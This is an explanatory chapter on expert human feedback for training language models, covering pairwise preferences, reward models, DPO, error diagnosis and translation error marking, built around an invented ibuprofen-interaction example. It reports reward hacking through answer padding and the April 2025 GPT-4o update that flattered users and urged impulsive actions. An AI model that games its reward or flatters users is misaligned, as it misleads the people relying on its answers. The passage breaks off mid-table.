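# Expert human feedback for training AI: pairwise ranking, error diagnosis and rubrics

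## What expert feedback is and how it differs from labelling data

Expert human feedback consists of judgements that people trained in a subject make about an AI model's output, which developers then use to train the model. In pairwise ranking, a cardiologist reads two replies to a patient's question and picks the better one. In error diagnosis, a lawyer marks the clause in a draft contract that would fail in court and explains why. A programmer writes a rubric, a list of criteria that a good solution has to meet, and another person or model applies it. Developers use all three kinds of feedback in post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into one that does what users ask.

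### How post-training works

A language model starts out as a base model, which only continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through post-training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. The input text is the prompt, and the output is the answer, whether it is a line of chat, a long document or a chain of actions.

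Both models had learned the fact. Post-training mostly changes which of its possible answers a model gives, and the gains can be large. Lambert reports that when the Allen Institute for AI redid only the post-training of OLMoE, a small open model, its average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48.

Developers have three main training methods. In instruction fine-tuning, they show the model prompts with good answers and train it to predict those answers piece by piece. In preference fine-tuning, they train it using people's judgements of whole answers, usually through a reward model, a second model that learns from those judgements to score any answer. In the newest method, a program scores the answers. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, Verma (2026) says that models learn form from the first method, taste from the second and judgement from the third. Unlike imitation,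 scoring can also steer a model away from bad answers.

Scores change the model through reinforcement learning. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe the loop. The developer takes a prompt, samples answers from the model, gives each answer a number called the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-reward answers become more likely. Then the loop starts again. With *x* for the prompt, *y* for the answer and *r* for the reward, training looks for the model with the highest average value of

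*r*(*x*, *y*) / *c* − D(new model ‖ starting model)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from their starting values, and the constant *c* sets the weight of the reward relative to that drift. The penalty keeps the language fluent and limits reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality of the output does not.

The reward is one kind of training signal, which is anything a developer derives from a judgement and uses to change the model, whether a number, a piece of text or a corrected answer. A signal helps only if it distinguishes between the answers the model actually gives. Clay and colleagues trained several models to produce a film quotation and rewarded only exact matches. Qwen2-7B, which already produced the line about 3.5% of the time, learned it after about forty steps without progress, but Qwen3-1.7B, which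 started at about 0.5%, never learned it. A reward that gives partial credit for near misses can teach even behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, so there is much to gain from graded judgements.

### What a program can check

One task in the same paper, a competition problem, is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The answer is 117. A program compares the model's final number with 117 and returns 1 or 0, so nobody has to read the model's response.

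*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls such tasks verifiable and contrasts them with tasks that have subjective criteria, such as aesthetics or creativity, where the reward has to come from human feedback, a preference model or another model's annotations. That split leaves out a lot of professional work. Whether a drug will hurt somebody's kidneys is a factual question, but no simple program can score a free-text reply by comparing it with an answer key. Judging the reply takes a reader who knows the facts, which makes expert feedback worth its cost. Rubrics are one attempt to make the scoring of these tasks somewhat more systematic, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the reward then depends heavily on the quality of whatever applies the criteria.

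### A question about ibuprofen

Take an invented example. A user takes two medicines for high blood pressure: lisinopril, which belongs to the group called ACE inhibitors, and hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic or "water pill". The user mentions both, and asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. The model produces two answers. Answer A reads:

> I'm sorry your back is hurting! Ibuprofen is a popular choice for this kind of pain.
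>
> - Dose: one or two 200 mg tablets, up to three times a day
> - Timing: at least four hours between doses
> - Food: taking it with a meal or snack is easier on your stomach
>
> Gentle walking and a warm compress can also help a lot. I hope you're back on your feet soon. Your doctor can advise you if you're unsure.

Answer B reads:

> Please ask a pharmacist before you take any. Combined with lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide, ibuprofen can damage your kidneys.

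The dosing advice in answer A agrees with the NHS's *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, but it is wrong for this user. *NSAIDs and blood pressure medicines*, from the New Zealand health-information service Healthify, calls the combination of an ACE inhibitor, a diuretic and an anti-inflammatory painkiller the "triple whammy" and rates it as unsafe. The prescribing information that the FDA, the American drug regulator, carries for tablets combining the user's two medicines similarly warns that, in people on diuretics, adding such a painkiller to lisinopril may worsen kidney function, up to acute renal failure, though the effect is usually reversible.

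The omission is easy to miss because nothing in answer A hints at how the three drugs can together harm the kidneys. When blood flow drops, kidneys keep filtering by widening the vessel that leads in and narrowing the one that leads out. Ibuprofen hinders the widening, lisinopril hinders the narrowing, and the diuretic can contribute to the drop by lowering the volume of fluid. *NSAIDs and Acute Kidney Injury* (2013), from Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines regulator, cites a study in which acute kidney injury was 31% more frequent on all three drugs than on the two blood-pressure drugs alone, and 82% more frequent in the first thirty days.

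Answer B has faults too. Healthify tells people on lisinopril and a diuretic not to use these painkillers and to ask for a safer option, which is firmer than "ask first". The NHS's *Taking lisinopril with other medicines and herbal supplements* only tells patients to let their doctor know. Answer B also offers no alternative for the user's sore back, although the NHS suggests that people who can take paracetamol try it before ibuprofen.

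### Labels and evaluative judgements

Long before chatbots, people prepared data for machine learning, mostly by labelling it. A label is a category, such as "cat" or "spam", that a rater assigns to an item from a fixed list. An evaluative judgement is a person's assessment of how good an answer is, in what respect, or why. Four questions help to tell them apart: whether the options are fixed beforehand, whether there is a correct value independent of the rater, whether the rater's reason matters, and whether the judgement becomes outdated as the model changes.

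*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example of labelling. The team wanted to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments, and hired crowd raters, who are paid but not tested for knowledge of the subject. In a pilot, ten raters judged whether each comment was anti-immigrant. Agreement was very low, with a kappa of 0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, because raters drew the line between criticising a policy and attacking a group in different places. The team then split the question in two. Raters judged whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if it did, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment was labelled anti-immigrant if both answers were yes. Agreement on a comparable measure rose to between 0.43 and 0.49, but the raters were also new and had passed a screening,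 so splitting the question may not explain the whole improvement.

In labelling, most of the thinking goes into writing the list, before the labelling starts. Hakimi and colleagues could even give GPT-5.2 the same guidelines, and it labelled about 26,000 comments for $28. Classifiers trained on those labels beat classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels for three of the four language models they tried.

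Raters comparing two answers also choose from a fixed set of options. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test set for models that grade other models, they choose A, B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. But both answers are new to the rater, who has to work out what makes one more truthful than the other. This took about twelve minutes per example, whereas the TikTok study paid each rater for three hours to label some 1,100 comments in its main round, or about ten seconds per comment. Error diagnosis differs even more from labelling, because nobody can list in advance everything that might be wrong with an answer.

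It can be hard to tell whether a label has a correct value independent of the rater. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) separates objective features, such as whether a software call succeeded, from subjective ones such as harmfulness, quality and tone, which need several raters because raters often disagree. Hate speech is subjective by that division. Yet when an independent expert relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's labels, the expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them. Agreement was 96.3% on the 81 comments that the crowd had labelled unanimously and 71.8% on the 39 that had split the crowd. Although this is only one expert and a small sample, it suggests that a written definition can create a value for people to converge on, at least for comments that aren't borderline.

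Rating answers A and B involves both a fact and a choice. The danger to the kidneys exists regardless of who does the rating, but the rater, or whoever instructs the rater, decides how much a kind tone should count.

The main difference between expert feedback and labelling is that feedback includes reasons. The expert in the TikTok study wrote notes on 45 of the 120 comments, one of them "restrictive position, but no clear derogation". A classifier trained on the labels gets only the yes or the no, without the notes. The notes became useful when the researchers looked at the errors of a second labelling model, Qwen3.5. Its labels differed from the expert's on 29 comments, and in 26 of those it had marked hostility where the expert had not. The notes suggested two recurring errors. The model inferred references to immigrants whom the text never mentions, and it mistook criticism of policy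 for hatred of people.

When raters compare answers, the reason for a preference can reverse what a model should learn from it. Suppose two raters both vote for answer B, one because it is short and the other because it mentions the kidneys. A model that picks up the first reason will learn to be brief, and may then recommend ibuprofen to this patient without mentioning the risk to the kidneys.

Expert feedback also tends to go out of date sooner than labels do. The label on a TikTok comment from 2024 holds for as long as the definition does, however often anyone retrains a classifier, but a judgement of an answer concerns what one version of a model did. Once training has fixed the model's failure to mention the kidney risk, another thousand comparisons like A against B will teach it very little. By then it may have a new fault, such as warning every healthy 25-year-old about renal failure,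 that no rater has yet judged. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe methods that revise the criteria during training for this reason, though the criteria and the model may then drift together. Because the medical fact stays the same, a criterion such as "names the kidney risk" probably goes out of date more slowly than a comparison between two particular texts.

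### Marking an answer "harmful"

Some tasks fall between labelling and expert feedback. Suppose a developer asks raters to mark each answer "harmful" or "not harmful". In form this is labelling, because raters choose between two options set in advance, and *Seven simple steps* uses this pair as its example of discrete labels.

Answer A is polite and gives the standard dose, so a crowd rater would reasonably mark it "not harmful". A pharmacist who has read the prompt would mark it "harmful", but would probably accept the same text for a user who takes no other medicines and has no kidney trouble. The mark depends on who is asking and on what the rater knows about drugs, and "harmful" alone doesn't show the developer which sentence to fix. It resembles an evaluative judgement on three of the four questions, and on the fourth it has only the format of a label.

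A developer could turn this kind of judgment into a rule that marks an answer "harmful" if it gives a dose of an anti-inflammatory to someone who has named an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic. A careful crowd rater with a list of drug names could apply that rule in seconds. The rater would be labelling, because the expertise went into writing the rule, much as the TikTok team's thinking went into their two questions. Expert feedback and labelling therefore differ by degree, depending on how much of the judging somebody has done before the rater starts. The rule will also miss any dangerous combination that nobody thought to include.

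### Three records of the same two answers

Here is what a pharmacist might enter about answers A and B under each form of feedback.

| Form | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | Worse | Better |
| Error diagnosis | Serious omission at the dosing advice: ibuprofen with lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide can injure the kidneys. "Ask your doctor if unsure" does not repair it, because the user has no cause to feel unsure. | Minor omission: no safer painkiller. |
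| Rubric: names the kidney risk | Not met | Met |
| Rubric: tells the user to consult a pharmacist or doctor before the first dose | Not met | Met |
| Rubric: suggests a safer painkiller to ask about | Not met | Not met |

The preference takes one click and is used to train a reward model. The diagnosis takes longest to write and could become a corrected answer. Once each criterion has a weight, the criteria add up to a score, and a model grader (a language model that applies the rubric in place of a person) can reuse them on the next hundred answers to the same prompt. A developer who has only the preference knows just that the expert preferred answer B. They would need many more comparisons, with other drugs and other patients, before a reward model could learn that kidneys mattered.

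## Pairwise preference: what a comparison records and how it becomes a reward

A pairwise preference records only which of two answers to the same prompt is better. When the pharmacist picks answer B over answer A, the record doesn't show why the pharmacist preferred B or by how much. B may still be a bad answer, since the pharmacist could have picked the less dangerous of two dangerous answers.

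### Comparing, rating and ranking

A rating is a score for one answer on its own, such as 4 out of 5. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a rating with two possible values. A ranking puts several answers to one prompt in order, so it contains a comparison for every pair, or six comparisons for four answers. A graded preference is a comparison that includes a margin, such as "slightly better" or "much better".

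In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with his textbook, Lambert describes two graded scales. One has five points, with a tie in the middle. The other, which Anthropic used for its early Claude models, has eight points and no tie, so raters had to favor one answer. Lambert says almost everyone reduces such records to a chosen and a rejected answer before training, and keeps any ratings separately. A rating of "much better" then has the same effect on the model as "slightly better".

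### From Thurstone to InstructGPT

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed measuring qualities that have no physical unit by asking people to compare things two at a time. In his model every item has a true score, each comparison adds random noise, and the item with the higher score after noise gets the vote. Items with close scores therefore split the votes, while an item with a much higher score gets nearly all of them. Thurstone assumed that the noise follows a normal distribution. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, in *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs* (1952), used the logistic curve instead, which has almost the same shape and makes the scores easier to compute.

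Christiano and colleagues brought human comparisons into deep reinforcement learning in 2017, and OpenAI applied them to summaries in 2020. In 2022 OpenAI used them to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and Anthropic used them for its early assistants. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces the public datasets since then. The first general-purpose datasets, from 2022 and 2023, came from crowd raters or volunteers with few quality checks. Some later teams replaced the raters with GPT-4, which tends to favour its own style of answer. Other teams kept human raters but trained and tested them before collecting their comparisons.

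### From a vote to a reward

A reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer, which turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a number. Suppose that, partway through training, it gives the friendly answer A a reward of 1.2 and answer B a reward of 0.2. The Bradley–Terry model turns the two rewards into a prediction of the vote:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

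The difference is 1.0 and exp(−1) is 0.37, so the probability is 1/1.37, or 0.73. The reward model predicts that roughly three raters in four will choose answer A.

When a rater votes, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to that vote. If a crowd rater chooses A, which had a probability of 0.73, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If a pharmacist chooses B, which had a probability of only 0.27, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. The loss uses a logarithm because the probability of a set of independent votes is the product of their separate probabilities, and logarithms turn a product into a sum. The rewards with the lowest total loss therefore make the raters' actual votes most probable.

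Each vote also shifts the rewards, and votes to which the model assigned a lower probability shift them more. The crowd rater's vote raises A's reward and lowers B's with a weight of 0.27, while the pharmacist's vote does the opposite with a weight of 0.73. The pharmacist's vote has the larger weight only because the model assigned it a lower probability, and anyone else's vote for B would count the same. The shifts balance when 73 raters in 100 choose A, because 73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73. If only 27 raters in 100 notice the danger to the kidneys, the reward model will therefore end up scoring the dangerous answer one point higher.

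The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to both doesn't change the result, so a reward of 1.2 means little by itself. Real datasets also tend to have only one verdict per pair, so the reward model has to generalise across pairs rather than rely on vote counts for each one. It scores every answer with the same parameters, so a vote for B also raises the reward of similar answers, whether they are similar because they name a drug interaction or because they are short.

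### Direct preference optimisation

Developers can also skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the votes.

DPO starts from the same goal as reinforcement learning, the highest average of *r*/*c* minus the drift from the starting model. That problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(*r*/*c*), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Turned round, the same equation gives the reward:

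*r*(*y*) = *c* × log(new(*y*) / start(*y*)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here new(*y*) and start(*y*) are the probabilities that the new and the starting model give to answer *y*. The prompt term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and what remains can go straight into the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*c* × [log(new(B) / start(B)) − log(new(A) / start(A))]))

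The language model in effect serves as its own reward model, and the loss is again the negative log of the probability of the actual vote. When training starts, the two models are identical, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of answer B and halves that of answer A, with *c* set to 1, the bracket is log 4, the probability of the pharmacist's vote rises to 0.8, and the loss drops to 0.22.

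DPO takes less computing but has two drawbacks. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can reduce the loss while making the preferred answer less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. In its basic form, DPO also learns only from the pairs in the dataset, whereas a separate reward model can score new answers from the language model. Wang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning with a reward model because it had done substantially better than DPO in their earlier work on similar data.

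### Why compare instead of scoring?

Asking for a comparison isn't obviously wise, because it records less information than a pair of scores. It shows which answer is better, but not how good either one is. The case for comparing rests on the premises that people are better at telling things apart than at measuring them, and that comparisons don't need a shared scale.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested the first premise in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 crowd workers in each, reported in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). Some workers estimated a number for each item, and the rest saw the items in pairs and picked the larger. Five of the tasks had known answers. The researchers converted the estimates into comparisons and counted the mistakes.

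| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

People probably don't compare two circles by first estimating each area, because the two columns of errors would then be about equal, and they aren't. The times make comparison look slightly faster than it is, because the workers who compared had only half as many answers to enter. The other two tasks, judging advertising taglines and search results, had no correct answers, so the team counted disagreements instead. Comparing produced fewer in both tasks, though for taglines the difference was only 29% to 31%.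 *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed six experiments of this kind and found that direct comparisons differed most clearly from scores converted into comparisons in the more subjective tasks. None of these experiments involved experts. A pharmacist who has used a severity scale for years may well give better scores than a stranger guessing the distance between two cities.

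The second premise is that raters use scales differently. One teacher may give a 7 out of 10 to an answer that another would give a 9, and a rater's own standard may drift over an afternoon. A comparison avoids this problem because the same person judges both answers at the same moment. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) considers the extreme case, in which two reviewers each score one conference paper and their scales may be distorted in any way. Many people conclude that such scores are useful only for showing how each reviewer ranks papers, so a reviewer's score for a single paper provides no information.

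That conclusion goes slightly too far, because scores keep some information even when nobody knows the raters' scales. Suppose a harsh reviewer would give a good paper 3 and a bad one 2, while a generous reviewer would give them 9 and 7. If each reviewer is randomly assigned one of the papers, the good paper either loses by 7 to 3 or wins by 9 to 2. The gap is wider when the better paper has the higher score, and this is true on average however the scales are distorted, as long as each reviewer scores better papers higher. A rule that picks the higher-scoring paper more than half the time, and more often as the gap grows, will therefore beat a coin toss. Calibration is still a good reason to prefer comparisons.

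Even if both premises hold, each comparison supplies only one bit. Shah and colleagues showed that, under Thurstone's model, the error in the estimated scores shrinks in proportion to the number of judgements whether people compare items or score them individually, so the choice between the methods depends on how noisy a single judgement is. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) likewise gives a condition for choosing between them that doesn't depend on the number of items or judgements. Comparing works less well when the items are far apart in quality, because the same one wins every time and further votes add almost nothing. Shah and colleagues advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers, and using comparisons if their noise is low enough.

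### What a vote leaves out

The strongest objection to comparisons is that they don't record how much better one answer is than the other. Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a chatbot. On the ibuprofen prompt, the careful version warns about the kidneys and the polished version recommends two tablets. On two other prompts, about a packing list and a birthday card, both versions do the job, but the polished one has a nicer layout. Raters prefer the polished version by two votes to one, because a vote for a warning that might prevent kidney damage, or conceivably a death, counts the same as a vote for a nicer layout.

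Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use a similar example, in which correcting a medical error is worth 100 units and each of two cosmetic improvements is worth 0.2. They also prove that no training method can solve the problem using comparisons alone. In their proof, one model is better on the first of two prompts and another is better on the second. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their raters would produce identical data, so any method will choose the same model for both developers, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

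How often an answer wins measures how easy the difference is to see, so it is a poor measure of the margin, even though a big improvement might be expected to win more often than a small one. If 99 raters in 100 prefer an answer without an obvious typing error, and 99 in 100 prefer an answer without an obviously lethal dose, the difference in reward fitted by Bradley–Terry is ln 99, or about 4.6, in both cases. If the danger is harder to notice, as with the three drugs, and only 60 raters in 100 prefer the safer answer, the difference is ln 1.5, or about 0.4, and the typing error looks more than ten times as important. With only one vote per pair, there is no frequency to measure.

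Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took 6–10% longer than a plain vote. The team then trained models to reproduce the amounts. In a small test where raters could also say which of two whole models they preferred, the method with amounts picked the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. Results from full training runs were more mixed. The method with amounts reproduced raters' choices about as often as DPO (51.6% and 51.1%), but did better when the researchers weighted each pair by the amount (56.7% and 52.8%). DPO did better on pairs that differed only in style. This is roughly the pattern one would hope for if the amounts are meaningful, although the payments were hypothetical and the raters had no professional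 experience of pricing medical errors.

More votes wouldn't necessarily help. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) assume unlimited, error-free comparisons and still find that training can miss the best model. They treat prompts as voters and ways of answering as candidates. Suppose a model can't tell risky questions from harmless ones and has to answer them all the same way. The values below are invented to fit their example.

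| | Brief answer | Answer with a safety check | "Ask your doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harmless prompt | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second harmless prompt | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ibuprofen prompt | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total value | 2 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Comparisons won | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The safety check has the highest total value but does not come first on any prompt. Standard preference training favours the option that wins the most comparisons, here the brief answer. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general result. For any starting model and any training method that uses only comparisons, there is a goal for which the resulting model falls short of the best achievable one, by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of ways of answering that the model has learned.

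This theorem is about the worst case. It doesn't show that medicine or law is such a case, though both look like candidates because one rare, severe error can outweigh many small improvements. The paper has some evidence from reasoning tasks. On 50 questions, the researchers paired two correct answers, one that went straight to the solution and one that backtracked to check itself, and a model standing in for a human rater mostly chose the direct one. In theory, adding a small number of scored judgements to the comparisons is enough to keep the shortfall within a fixed factor. These judgements could be as simple as a flag on especially bad answers, which a pharmacist could add to answer A in a second.

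### Specialists, machines and teachers

Developers still use comparisons but now ask more of the raters. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset from NVIDIA, more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions compared answers to over 40,000 prompts. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge answers to science questions and work experience as software engineers to judge code. They chose one of six grades, ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, or marked neither answer as valid. They also explained each choice in a sentence or two.

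Three to five people judged every pair. Wang and colleagues kept the three grades that lay closest together, discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points, and averaged the rest. They report very high agreement, but they calculated it after these deletions. For training they used a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that gives strong preferences more weight, which partly answers the objection about margins. The weighting is still rough, since nobody has established that "much better" is worth three times "slightly better". The grades may also depend on who organises the work. Raters hired through one company gave mostly firm verdicts, while those hired through another, who judged the prompts in languages other than English, hedged more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies trained their raters differently, or that the second group had easier prompts.

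The best reward models from this data scored 82.4% and 73.7% on two tests of telling good answers from bad ones, where the previous best had scored 70.1% and 64.3%. But a reward model trained only on the code comparisons did poorly on tests of whether code was correct. The instructions had told the software engineers to consider comments and coding style too, which the tests ignored. The data also has a gap that matters for expert feedback, because the guidelines told raters to skip any prompt that asked for medical, legal or financial advice. They would have skipped the question about ibuprofen.

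Specialists are slow and expensive, so other developers use people mainly to guide labelling by language models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million existing pairs and trained on 26 million of them. People checked a small share under a strict protocol. The team trained a reward model on labels from language models, tested it against the human labels, and looked for more pairs like the ones it got wrong. They added up to eight similar pairs for each mistake, and up to three for a pair the model got right with a probability of 0.73. Language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. After eight rounds, the process ran on the remaining millions of pairs without people.

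The human contribution was small but seems to account for most of the improvement. In a test on the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The gain also depended on the information and tools annotators had. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. Those who also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt needed added 1.1, and those who had search engines, AI assistants and the full protocol as well added 3.2. The finished model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 92.8% and 80.0% on the two tests above, well ahead of the much larger models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference.

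Comparisons can also come from work that experts are doing anyway. Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025), in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, collected them during marking in a university probability course. For each student's solution, a teaching assistant saw two suggested comments and could send one, edit one or write a new comment. Choosing a suggestion produced one pair, while editing or writing produced two, because the teaching assistant's text was treated as preferred to both suggestions. After each assignment, the researchers used DPO to train a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on an average of 1,408 examples, and the new version wrote suggestions for the next assignment.

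In a blind test, ten current or former members of the course staff preferred this model's comments 56.8% of the time and those of GPT-4o, a far stronger general model, 40.2% of the time. They found the trained model's comments more specific and encouraging, but sometimes too wordy. During marking, though, the assistants wrote their own comments for between 49% and 71% of solutions in the four rounds without technical problems. The study shows that a modest number of expert choices can train a small model to match one teaching team's preferences. The researchers didn't measure whether students learned more from the comments.

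### Length and flattery

Raters vote on whole answers, so a reward model can learn to reward anything that winning answers have in common. If thorough answers tend to win and to be long, length alone will predict votes quite well, and it is much easier to detect than thoroughness.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect in the reward model they trained on their English comparisons. When both answers were short, the model gave the correct one the higher reward 84.6% of the time. When the correct answer was short and the incorrect one was long, the figure dropped to 59.8%, not much better than chance. For a second reward model, trained on the comparisons in other languages, it dropped only from 84.7% to 78.3%, so the effect seems to depend on the training data. A pharmacist would recognise the same problem in answers A and B, where the long, well-organised answer is the dangerous one.

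Reinforcement learning can then turn this weakness into reward hacking. If padding is the easiest way to raise the score, the language model will learn to pad its answers, and benchmarks may not reveal the problem. On Arena Hard, where another language model judges the answers, training with the English reward model, which favored length, raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 62.4 to 87.0. Training with the reward model that was more resistant to length raised it only to 69.8. The English comparisons may have been more informative, but the judge may also have favored long answers.

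Flattery has a similar effect, because people tend to like answers that agree with them and may prefer one even if it is wrong. Suppose the user in the ibuprofen example had written "I'm sure it's fine, but can I take ibuprofen?" An answer that opens by confirming this would please most users, who would learn about the risk to their kidneys later, if at all.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

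OpenAI ran into this problem on a large scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as sycophantic: it flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

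OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its longer account, OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are ordinary users' ratings of single answers, not experts' comparisons, but they share the weakness of a plain vote because they don't show whether the user liked the facts or the compliment. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it calls this an early assessment and didn't publish the data behind it.

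Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the model generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran a trial with a small number of users, looking at clicks, usage and side-by-side preferences, and those users seemed to like the model. The warning came from the expert testers, experienced designers of model behaviour who spend time talking to each new version. Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

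OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of a few testers' impressions. It released the update because the signals from users were positive, and later called this "the wrong call". It has since committed to blocking releases over such impressions even when user trials look good. The testers had noticed a real problem, but "slightly off" didn't specify what was wrong or which sentences were at fault, which must have made their feedback harder to weigh against data showing that users were satisfied.

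## Error diagnosis: finding, locating and explaining what is wrong

A full diagnosis of an error has five parts: detecting that something is wrong, locating it, classifying it, grading its severity and identifying its cause. OpenAI's testers detected a problem when they reported that the new model felt off, but they did little of the rest.

Suppose a pharmacist performs all five on answer A, which gives the usual ibuprofen dose to somebody on lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide. To detect the error, the pharmacist has to know about the interaction and notice that the answer never mentions the user's two medicines. The error is awkward to locate because no sentence in the answer is false for people in general. The pharmacist settles on the dosing line, because the user would act on it. The pharmacist classifies the error as an omission of safety information, rather than a false statement or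 a bad tone, and rates its severity as major because the user could suffer a kidney injury.

The remaining step is to explain the cause. Anyone who knows what to look for can see from the text that Answer A treats the user as someone who takes no other medicines, but it is harder to tell why the model did this. It may never have learned about the interaction, or it may have learned about it and failed to apply it here. Asking the model directly whether the three drugs are safe together would help settle this. The difference matters to developers because a model that lacks a fact probably needs different training from one that has the fact and doesn't use it.

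### Error marking in translation

Translation evaluators have worked this way for over a decade. In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics scheme (MQM), which came out of two EU research projects, a rater highlights each error in a translation and gives it a category and a severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) set out the standard way of scoring these errors in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They argue that any score already depends on the errors the rater noticed, so it is better to record the errors first and calculate the score from them.

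Their main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale (such as date and currency formats). Each has subcategories, so an accuracy error may be a mistranslation, an omission, an addition or untranslated text. A major error is a real mistake in meaning or grammar, a minor one is a smaller imperfection, and a neutral mark records a matter of taste. The weights are as follows.

| Error | Weight |
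|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to mark | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral mark | 0 |

Raters mark at most five errors per segment, so scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 25. Suppose a German leaflet tells patients not to take ibuprofen with lisinopril and to ask their pharmacist. The English version reads "Take ibuprofen with lisinopril and ask your apothecary", with no full stop. One rater marks the missing "not" as a major omission, "apothecary" as a minor terminology error and the missing full stop as a minor punctuation error, for a score of 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1. A second rater ignores the full stop and gives a 6. A third reads too fast, catches only "apothecary" and gives a 1. The segment's score is the average, about 4.4.

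Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for practical reasons. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and kept the one that best balanced a stable ranking of systems against the ability to tell them apart. They also dropped a "critical" level, because what counts as critical depends on the context. The missing "not" therefore counts the same as five clumsy word choices, which is hard to defend in a medical leaflet. Pairwise votes have a similar problem with margins, but this one is easier to fix because the marks are still on file. A developer who cares about patient safety can raise the weight of some errors without having anyone reread the leaflet.

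### How professionals changed a ranking

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks translation systems every year. In 2020, crowd workers rated its Chinese to English translations from 0 to 100, and a mix of researchers and translators did the same for English to German. Freitag and colleagues took ten sets of translations in each direction, including two or three by humans, and had professional translators mark the errors. Six professionals worked on each direction, with three marking each segment while able to see the whole document. They marked 1,418 segments for English to German and 2,000 for Chinese to English. For comparison, the team also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rate the translations from 0 to 6.

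| Translation | Rank from WMT ratings | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| German, human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
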